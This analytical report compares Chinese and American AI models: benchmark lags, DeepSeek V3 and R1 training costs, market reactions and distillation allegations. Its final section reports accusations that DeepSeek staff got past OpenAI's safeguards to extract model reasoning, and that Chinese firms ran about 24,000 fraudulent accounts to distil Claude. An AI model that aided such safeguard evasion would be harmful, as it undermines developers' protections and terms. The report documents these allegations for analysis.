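| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |
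| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On eight of the nine benchmarks, the two models' odds of solving a task differ by a factor of about five at most, partly because each benchmark includes tasks that both models solve or both fail. On the ninth, OTIS-AIME, GPT-5.5 solved every problem, so its odds have no finite value to compare.

### Why the estimates disagree

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results, and V4 Pro did worst on three that DeepSeek had left out. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that are not public. Developers can train on public tests, either deliberately or because the answers are widely available online, but they can't easily train on tasks they have never seen.

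Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who write a newsletter on open models, criticised CAISI's result in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), pointing out that those same three tests account for most of the gap. CAISI ran only part of the cyber benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The weighting strengthens their case, because CAISI weighted five subject areas equally and V4 Pro took only one test in cyber and one in abstract reasoning. If the weights apply to V4 Pro's nine tests alone, the three bad results make up half the total weight. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests and still finished 199 points below it.

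They also objected that CAISI gave the models basic tools and a fixed budget, when developers train them to work inside much richer coding software. This is true, but it applies to American models as well, and nobody has shown whether it hurts Chinese or American models more. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

The best reply to the criticism is that CAISI's result matches the analysis of 17 benchmarks, which also found a lag of eight months or more on private tests and a much shorter one on public tests. But private tests may have their own bias. CAISI notes that a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If those parties include American companies whose closed models run on their own servers, the leak would favour the American models.

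The statistics are another source of doubt. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard tools come from human testing, whereas AI benchmarks have far more questions, fewer test-takers, and abilities that may cluster. CAISI's analysis used 35 models as its test-takers.

Some of the dispute is only about dates. Brand and Lambert preferred Epoch AI's index, which they read as showing a gap of three to seven months since R1. Epoch later reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It put the average gap in ability at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

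The American scores help to explain this. They hardly moved between GPT-5 in August 2025 and mid-November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, just above GPT-5. It was eight months behind counting from GPT-5, the last American leader it had beaten, or five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first that was ahead of it. That same month, CAISI placed V4 Pro at about GPT-5's level. The two organisations disagreed much less about how good the best Chinese models were than their estimates of eight and four months suggest.

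Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, using leaderboard ratings. Such ratings come from users' votes, as on Chatbot Arena, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Adding 10,000 points to every rating would leave the differences unchanged but shrink the percentage to almost nothing. With top ratings near 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. This result is informative about everyday chat but is weak evidence about hard tasks, where most voters can't tell which answer is right.

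Bloomberg Intelligence, which also measured the gap in percentages, found that Chinese models' shortfall had dropped from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The shortfall had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a shortfall of about 3 percent. A shortfall in test scores tends to shrink as the tests become easy for all models, so these figures can fall even if Chinese models remain just as many months behind the frontier.

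### Kimi K3 and the estimates of late 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights later that month. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking based on users' votes. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a gap of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

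The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined the claim in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology, long documents or advanced mathematics.

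The measured gap depended heavily on the index. On the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 came third and trailed by about a month and a half. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 estimated it at 155.5 (range 154 to 158) from the available results. That estimate put K3 between two American models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

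In the same month the British and American governments tested K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The testers based K3's overall cyber score on this second test alone. Both tests compare K3 with the best models of the time, so the results are compatible with a lag of about five months.

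*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking skill of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks one released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in this skill had narrowed. The analysis of 17 benchmarks, which covered many kinds of ability, had found the gap growing. Both findings could be true, and the evidence does not settle whether the overall gap was growing or shrinking.

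Estimates from the autumn do not settle the question either. In September Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the lag to as much as nine months. A range of four to nine months would cover most of the careful estimates for 2026, and all of it is below the 12-month threshold.

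### What a lag in months leaves out

All these measures date a model from its public release, and companies often have better models that the public can't use. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until April. Kimi K2.5 matched o3 nine months after the release and 13 months after the announcement, so o3 would pass the 12-month test if dated from its announcement. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American developers also tend to spend longer on safety testing before release, which scaling01 guessed could add another month to the true lead.

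Counting back from the best Chinese model also leaves out how far the leader has since moved ahead. Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 was well above K3's, but it did not change K3's lag of about five months. To account for this, scaling01 extended the trend to estimate when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level. The result was March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, though a single strong release could make this forecast wrong.

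A country also needs chips to run a model once it has one. The number and speed of its chips determine how many users it can serve and how many copies it can run on research and military work. One country may be able to do many times more of either than another with an equally good model. Benchmark scores do not measure this capacity or how many people choose to use a model. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent in the months after January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, a better model than R1, had a tenth of R1's downloads a month after release.

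A lag in months also does not show where China's AI capabilities come from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China produces with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation or spying. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down. China would soon catch up if most of its progress is its own, but its developers would slow down too if much of that progress depends on American models.

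## How much did the models cost, and did that make computing power matter less?

DeepSeek's final training runs for V3 and R1 together used chip time worth just under $6 million. The figure is believable, but it leaves out most of what the company spent on research. Comparable American models, measured the same way, took roughly eight to eleven times as much computing power, and a year of ordinary progress would have closed a good part of that gap. Nvidia's sales nearly doubled in the year after January 2025, when many investors had concluded that the world would need fewer AI chips.

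### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text V3 can handle took 119,000, and turning the pretrained model into an assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the dollar figure is notional. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for such chips, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

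DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement lists $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating example answers and $82,000 for R1 itself, again at $2 per GPU-hour. The $294,000 total excludes the cost of training V3, whose pretrained base R1 starts from. Training V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. Some headlines, such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, presented the smaller figure as the cost of the whole model.

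Neither figure includes failed attempts, trial runs or salaries, and DeepSeek said so about V3. The $294,000 for R1, for example, leaves out earlier tests of the method on a smaller model using A100s. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy SemiAnalysis tried to estimate DeepSeek's total spending. They compared the $6 million to a single line in a product's parts list. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and the rest H20s. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

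These estimates are uncertain. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, which summarizes the same article, puts the servers at $1.3 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 such chips would cost about $1 billion, but he relied on the same reported count. DeepSeek also shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading and answering users' questions as well as research. So $1.6 billion is no better than $5.6 million as an estimate of V3's development cost.

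Other companies' accounts allow a rough guess at the total cost of computing for V3 and R1. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their finances before going public. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, the total was about $26 million to $61 million. This estimate relies on only three companies, and each share has a wide margin of error.

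American companies have the same hidden costs, so a fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in a later study of the stock market, estimated $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people considered the best American model of its kind in 2024, cost "a few $10M's".

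Even these ratios depend on the hourly price. By Stanford's estimate, Llama cost 30 times as much as V3. But Llama used only 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.8 million against 2.8 million, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted. Stanford's estimate for Llama works out at about $5.50 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2 for V3. That difference in price explains most of the gap between the two ratios.

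### Do the numbers add up?

The earlier estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's pretraining is the product of 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens, and six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six operations are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Epoch AI's database lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked whether DeepSeek's cluster could have done that much arithmetic in the time. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so 2,048 of them running for 55 days could perform at most:

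2,048 × 55 × 86,400 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

V3 needed about 23 percent of that. Epoch called this rate unspectacular and suggested that the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much. It found no sign that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Eight months before DeepSeek published the cost of R1's extra training, Epoch guessed that it was about $1 million, more than three times the published figure. Epoch had warned that its largest uncertainty was the number of attempts per question in each round of training. It assumed 64, and DeepSeek later reported 16.

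DeepSeek's figures are arithmetically consistent with one another. Anyone can count the parameters because the weights are public, but outsiders can't check how many tokens DeepSeek used, as Amodei pointed out. Using twice as many tokens would have doubled the cost.

### Where the savings came from

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek designed each part of V3 around the limits of its chips. The largest saving in computation came from the mixture of experts. Each of 58 layers in V3 has 256 small specialist networks, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. Every token also passes through one shared network in each of these layers. Each specialist consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 parameters, so together the specialists hold about 654 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only a thirty-second of the specialists' parameters.

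V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, but that doesn't make it 18 times as efficient, because a model that used all 671 billion every time would probably be better. The design can also go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same few specialists, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek dealt with this by making small adjustments throughout training so that the router became more likely to choose underused specialists and less likely to choose overused ones.

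DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model needs when it writes. A language model draws on every earlier token to produce each new one, and it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text and can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 compresses the two lists into one short list. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at 93.3 percent, which lets the same memory hold about 15 times as much text. The method requires more arithmetic, however. According to Epoch, the part of the model that uses the cache takes as much computation as the rest once the text passes about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for an older Llama model. Pretraining does not use the cache, so the technique did little to reduce the $5.576 million figure. It made the finished model cheaper to run and helped with R1, whose training required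 V3 to write many long attempts at problems.

Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and let a chip do up to twice as many operations a second. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. To prevent this, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* explained that the gain is less than double for this reason. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been using 8-bit training for some time.

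The mixture of experts creates a problem of its own on chips with slow links. DeepSeek spread the specialists over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every layer. Epoch estimated the traffic for just the outward trip. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, and it goes to eight specialists in each of 58 layers:

2 × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

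Sending all of that over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, would take more than 11 days. The results also have to be sent back, and the exchange happens again when the training program calculates its adjustments, so communication alone could have lasted longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software, which moved data for one batch while the chips computed another. It also routed each token to specialists that were close together, so that more of the traffic used the links inside a server. The H800's internal links are less than half as fast as the H100's, but about four times as fast as the network between servers.

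A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B suggests that, of these techniques, the mixture of experts mattered most for training. Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters on every token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which required 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Llama took 11 times as many operations as V3 and 11 times as many chip-hours, so each chip did about the same amount of useful arithmetic per hour in both runs. Almost all of V3's saving in chip time therefore came from the mixture of experts, which reduced the arithmetic needed. The 8-bit numbers and the scheduling roughly made up for the extra traffic and the slower links.

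That does not explain why V3 was also the better model. DeepSeek trained it to predict several tokens ahead rather than just the next one, which helps a model learn more from the same text. V3 may also have had better training data, some of it possibly written by American models.

### Was the saving on trend?

Amodei argued that V3's low cost should not have surprised anyone who followed the industry. He based this on the compute multiplier, the factor by which a new technique cuts the computing power needed for the same ability. With a multiplier of 2, a developer can get for $5 million what used to cost $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of 2, and very occasionally finds one of 10. Their effects multiply, so four techniques with multipliers of 1.2 cut the cost by about half (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

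He guessed that better techniques and better hardware were together cutting the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was up to a year old by then, so a model as good should have cost a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two, meaning that a model at V3's level should have needed only half of Sonnet's computing power in the first place. Multiplying the two gives the expected saving:

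4 × 2 = 8

By his account, V3 saved no more than that and probably less. The new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected reduction.

Epoch's database lists 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Sonnet, eight times V3's total. This matches Amodei's figure almost exactly, but Epoch marks its Sonnet estimate as speculative. Amodei's "few $10M's" is also imprecise. If it means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about three and a half to nine times as much to train as V3.

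The expected saving is also uncertain. By Amodei's own dates, Sonnet was trained only seven to ten months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 3.2 in ten months rather than 4, which lowers the expected saving to about sixfold. His yearly rate also includes cheaper hardware, which should not count when comparing the number of computing operations used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives separate yearly factors of about 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms.

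The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined more than 200 results on two tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In later work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated a faster rate of about sixfold a year, but with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The table shows the saving each estimate predicts after ten months.

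| Estimate | Yearly factor | Expected saving if V3 equalled Sonnet | Expected saving if V3 was a factor of two behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.4 (1.6 to 4) | 4.8 (3.3 to 8) |
| Amodei, including hardware | 4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.5 (1 to 26) | 8.9 (2 to 52) |

An eightfold saving fits Amodei's fourfold-a-year trend only if V3 was well behind Sonnet. He put the gap at a factor of two, which he called "quite generous" to DeepSeek, and said Sonnet was much better at real programming work. DeepSeek's own tests partly support him. Sonnet's October 2024 version fixed 50.8 percent of a set of software faults, compared with V3's 42.0 percent, and it also did better on graduate-level science. But V3 scored 90.2 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with Sonnet's 78.3, and was far ahead in competitive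 programming. If the two models were about equal overall, V3's saving was roughly twice what the trend predicts, which would put DeepSeek about six months ahead of it. Epoch's best guess was that DeepSeek's software efficiency was instead about six months behind that of the leading American companies.

The yearly rate may be a poor guide to any single year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. Some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in computing power, and companies with few chips would benefit less from that progress.

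Amodei was right that V3's saving was in line with the industry's history, since an eightfold saving is well inside the published ranges. But those ranges are so wide that a threefold or twentyfold saving would also fit. The best central estimates suggest that DeepSeek did somewhat better than average. The evidence does not support a fiftyfold saving, which would have broken with that history.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored 139.6 on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as R1's 139.3. Epoch estimates that training it took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20% more than R1's 4.0 × 10²⁴.

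Amodei explained R1 separately, arguing that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million could bring huge gains. Several companies with strong base models could therefore build good reasoning models at about the same time. He expected this to end quickly as American companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this training. R1's $294,000 cost fits his account, as does the longer time Chinese developers later took to match o3 and GPT-5.

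### Why Nvidia's shares fell

Investors reasoned that if a company could train a model like R1 for a few million dollars, forecasts of chip sales were too high. R1's price seemed to confirm this. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

However, a model's price is a poor measure of the chips behind it. Epoch attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. Markets had not panicked a month earlier when Google released a reasoning model that, as Patel and colleagues also pointed out, was even cheaper than R1 and did as well on the few tests Google published.

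*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two occasions on which a Chinese model appeared to shake share prices. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured the change in closing prices from the first day of each period to the last.

| Change in price (%) | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
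| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| SOX index of semiconductor companies | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| MiniMax | not yet public | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not yet public | −35.1 |

The American market overall fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. In January 2025 the losses were concentrated among companies that sell computing power, while Meta, a large buyer of it, gained. In July 2026 the worst losses were at other Chinese developers. Taboga's explanation is that R1, unlike K3, revealed something new about the cost of AI. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used a lot of tokens to reach its answers, so running a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was therefore a new competitor at roughly the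 existing price, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else.

The explanation is plausible, but two episodes can't establish it. Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the models from other news. Both episodes occurred while companies were reporting their profits, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies in general and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Because other news could have raised prices as well as lowered them, he warned that the models may have caused larger falls than those observed. The choice of dates is also a problem, because R1 came out on 20 January but Taboga measured from the 24th, when market commentary said the reaction began. Nevertheless, Nvidia's 17 percent fall in one trading day is hard to explain without DeepSeek.

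### Why cheaper AI can need more chips

Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same three months a year later, according to Taboga. Most of this revenue comes from companies building and equipping data centres, so it is a fair guide to their spending on AI chips. Use of AI models grew faster. Taboga found that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, rose from about half a trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of this traffic going to the closed models of the four leading American companies fell from 64 percent to 23 percent, but the traffic to those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

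Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether it occurs depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose new techniques cut the computing power and the price of each task by a factor k, and that people respond by using k^ε times as much, where ε is the elasticity of demand. The total computing power they need then changes by a factor of:

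k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

If the cost falls to a quarter and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, use rises eightfold and the need for chips doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, use doubles and the need for chips halves. The investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that the elasticity was below 1.

Cheaper training also adds to demand for computing power, because a company that wants the best model spends the saving on a better one instead of making last year's model for less. Amodei expected companies to do this for as long as they could raise the money, and the evidence so far supports his prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, even though efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. If that growth continued to 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times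 as much computing power as today's.

Taboga's figures don't establish that what happened after R1 was the Jevons paradox in practice, though he describes it that way. Models became much more capable over those 18 months, and reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots did, so demand for chips might have grown as fast without any fall in cost. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its customers can switch models more easily than most. The figures do show that the investors' prediction was wrong, whatever the reason.

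Their logic could still prove right later. Cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips if people already had about as much AI as they wanted, or if larger training runs stopped producing noticeably better models. A shortage of electricity or investors' money could also keep companies from using the savings to grow. And customers can be slow to respond to price. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, when closed models still handled about 80 percent of traffic even though they cost around six times as much as open models, which performed about 90 percent as well.

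### How much computing power the frontier needs

The strong form of the second assumption, as restated for testing, was that no developer matches the best existing model with less than a tenth of the computing power used to train it. V3 did not clearly disprove this. Training it took about an eighth of the computing power used for Sonnet, and whether it matched Sonnet is debatable. R1 can't be used to test the assumption because OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train o1.

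Later models fit the rule even less well. In July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking, which Epoch estimates took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored 145.3 on Epoch's index. Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released 16 days earlier, scored 147.4, and Epoch's speculative estimate for its training is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times as many. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Even if Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is several times too high, Alibaba nearly matched one of the best models in the world with a small fraction of the computing power.

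All of these cheap models matched a level that another company had already reached, which is easier than getting there first. Denain and Wu point out that followers can skip many of the experiments the leader paid for, because they can read its publications, study its models, or simply know that something is possible. By Epoch's measure, no Chinese developer, however many chips it had, led the world at any point from 2023 to the end of 2025. So the strong form looks false for a company that wants to follow closely, but it may still be true for one that wants to lead.

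The weak form of the claim, that more chips give an equally skilled developer a better model, still holds because companies with larger clusters can also use DeepSeek's techniques. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy those techniques almost immediately.

Efficiency gains weaken any attempt to keep a rival from gaining a fixed ability. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. In January 2025, the threshold for American controls on model weights was 10²⁶ training operations. At the same rate of improvement, matching a model trained with that much computation in January 2025 would take no more computation than V3's training by early 2028.

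## How much did DeepSeek owe to distilling American models?

DeepSeek very probably gained something from American models, because the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek's staff of collecting such answers on purpose. The accusation is plausible, but OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to check it or to work out how much any copying helped. DeepSeek did not need American models to give R1 its skill at mathematical reasoning, which caused much of the alarm.

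### How distillation works

In distillation, engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. The student works through each of the teacher's answers one token at a time. Before each token it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

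If the student gave the teacher's token a 10 percent chance, the penalty is 2.3. At 90 percent it is only 0.1.

Distillation takes little compute because the student model gets a correction at every token. In the reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning, an answer thousands of tokens long gets one score, and the model must first find a good answer by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0 percent of the 2024 AIME problems. A version trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 solved 72.6 percent.

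Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as common and legitimate when a company uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. In 2025 people often confused three things, of which only the last is the charge against DeepSeek:

- **DeepSeek's small models.** DeepSeek used R1 to teach six Qwen and Llama models and put the word "Distill" in their names. Their teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so they are no evidence that R1 had an American one.
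- **AI-written text on the web.** People have posted large numbers of ChatGPT's answers online, and any developer that gathers web pages will pick some of them up. This could explain why V3 often called itself an OpenAI model.
- **Deliberate collection.** A company's staff can query a rival's model in bulk and train on the answers. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way.

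Web text and deliberate collection can leave the same traces in a finished model, such as OpenAI's turns of phrase. Telling them apart requires records of who queried OpenAI's models, when, and how much.

### What the accusers disclosed

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed on Fox News on 28 January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content*. In public, it said only that companies in China "and others" were constantly trying to distil American models. Data Center Dynamics noted that OpenAI had provided no proof.

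Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* reported an investigation by Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for software developers in 2024. This is the most relevant observation because DeepSeek was building V3 and R1 that year, but it doesn't show what the data contained or whether DeepSeek trained on it.

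The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) went further in its 16 April report, "DeepSeek Unmasked", finding it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee relied on a letter from OpenAI and on meetings with leaders of American AI companies, who expressed "high confidence" in the charge.

OpenAI wrote in the letter that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to obtain its models' reasoning, and that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its models. It also said that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter training data, and that DeepSeek had probably used leading open models to create training text. The committee accused DeepSeek's staff of buying accounts under false identities.

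This is the most detailed public charge about R1, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for it, because the committee quoted one passage of the letter and published no logs, dates or volumes. The resemblance in phrasing is weak evidence, since training on AI-written web pages could produce it too. The claim about grading is more interesting, because a model can learn from a rival's judgements without copying its answers. DeepSeek, however, reports that programs graded R1-Zero's answers and that it used V3 when later stages needed a model as judge.

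The word "unlawful" also goes beyond the evidence. The committee cited OpenAI's terms of use, which are a contract. Even Just Security, which argues for sanctions on DeepSeek, calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets.

OpenAI renewed its accusation in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using increasingly sophisticated methods to train the next generation of R1. The News quoted OpenAI as saying it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) described the memo as covering conduct that had continued over the previous year, so the charge is mainly about R1's successors.

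Anthropic published its own accusation against three Chinese companies on 23 February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
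| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic gave more detail than OpenAI had, disclosing volumes and saying it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But it gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and named no DeepSeek model, so nobody can tell whether any of that activity helped R1. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic reported, and its total was under a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil its own small models. Even a small set can be useful, though, since DeepSeek needed only thousands of examples to make R1's answers more readable.

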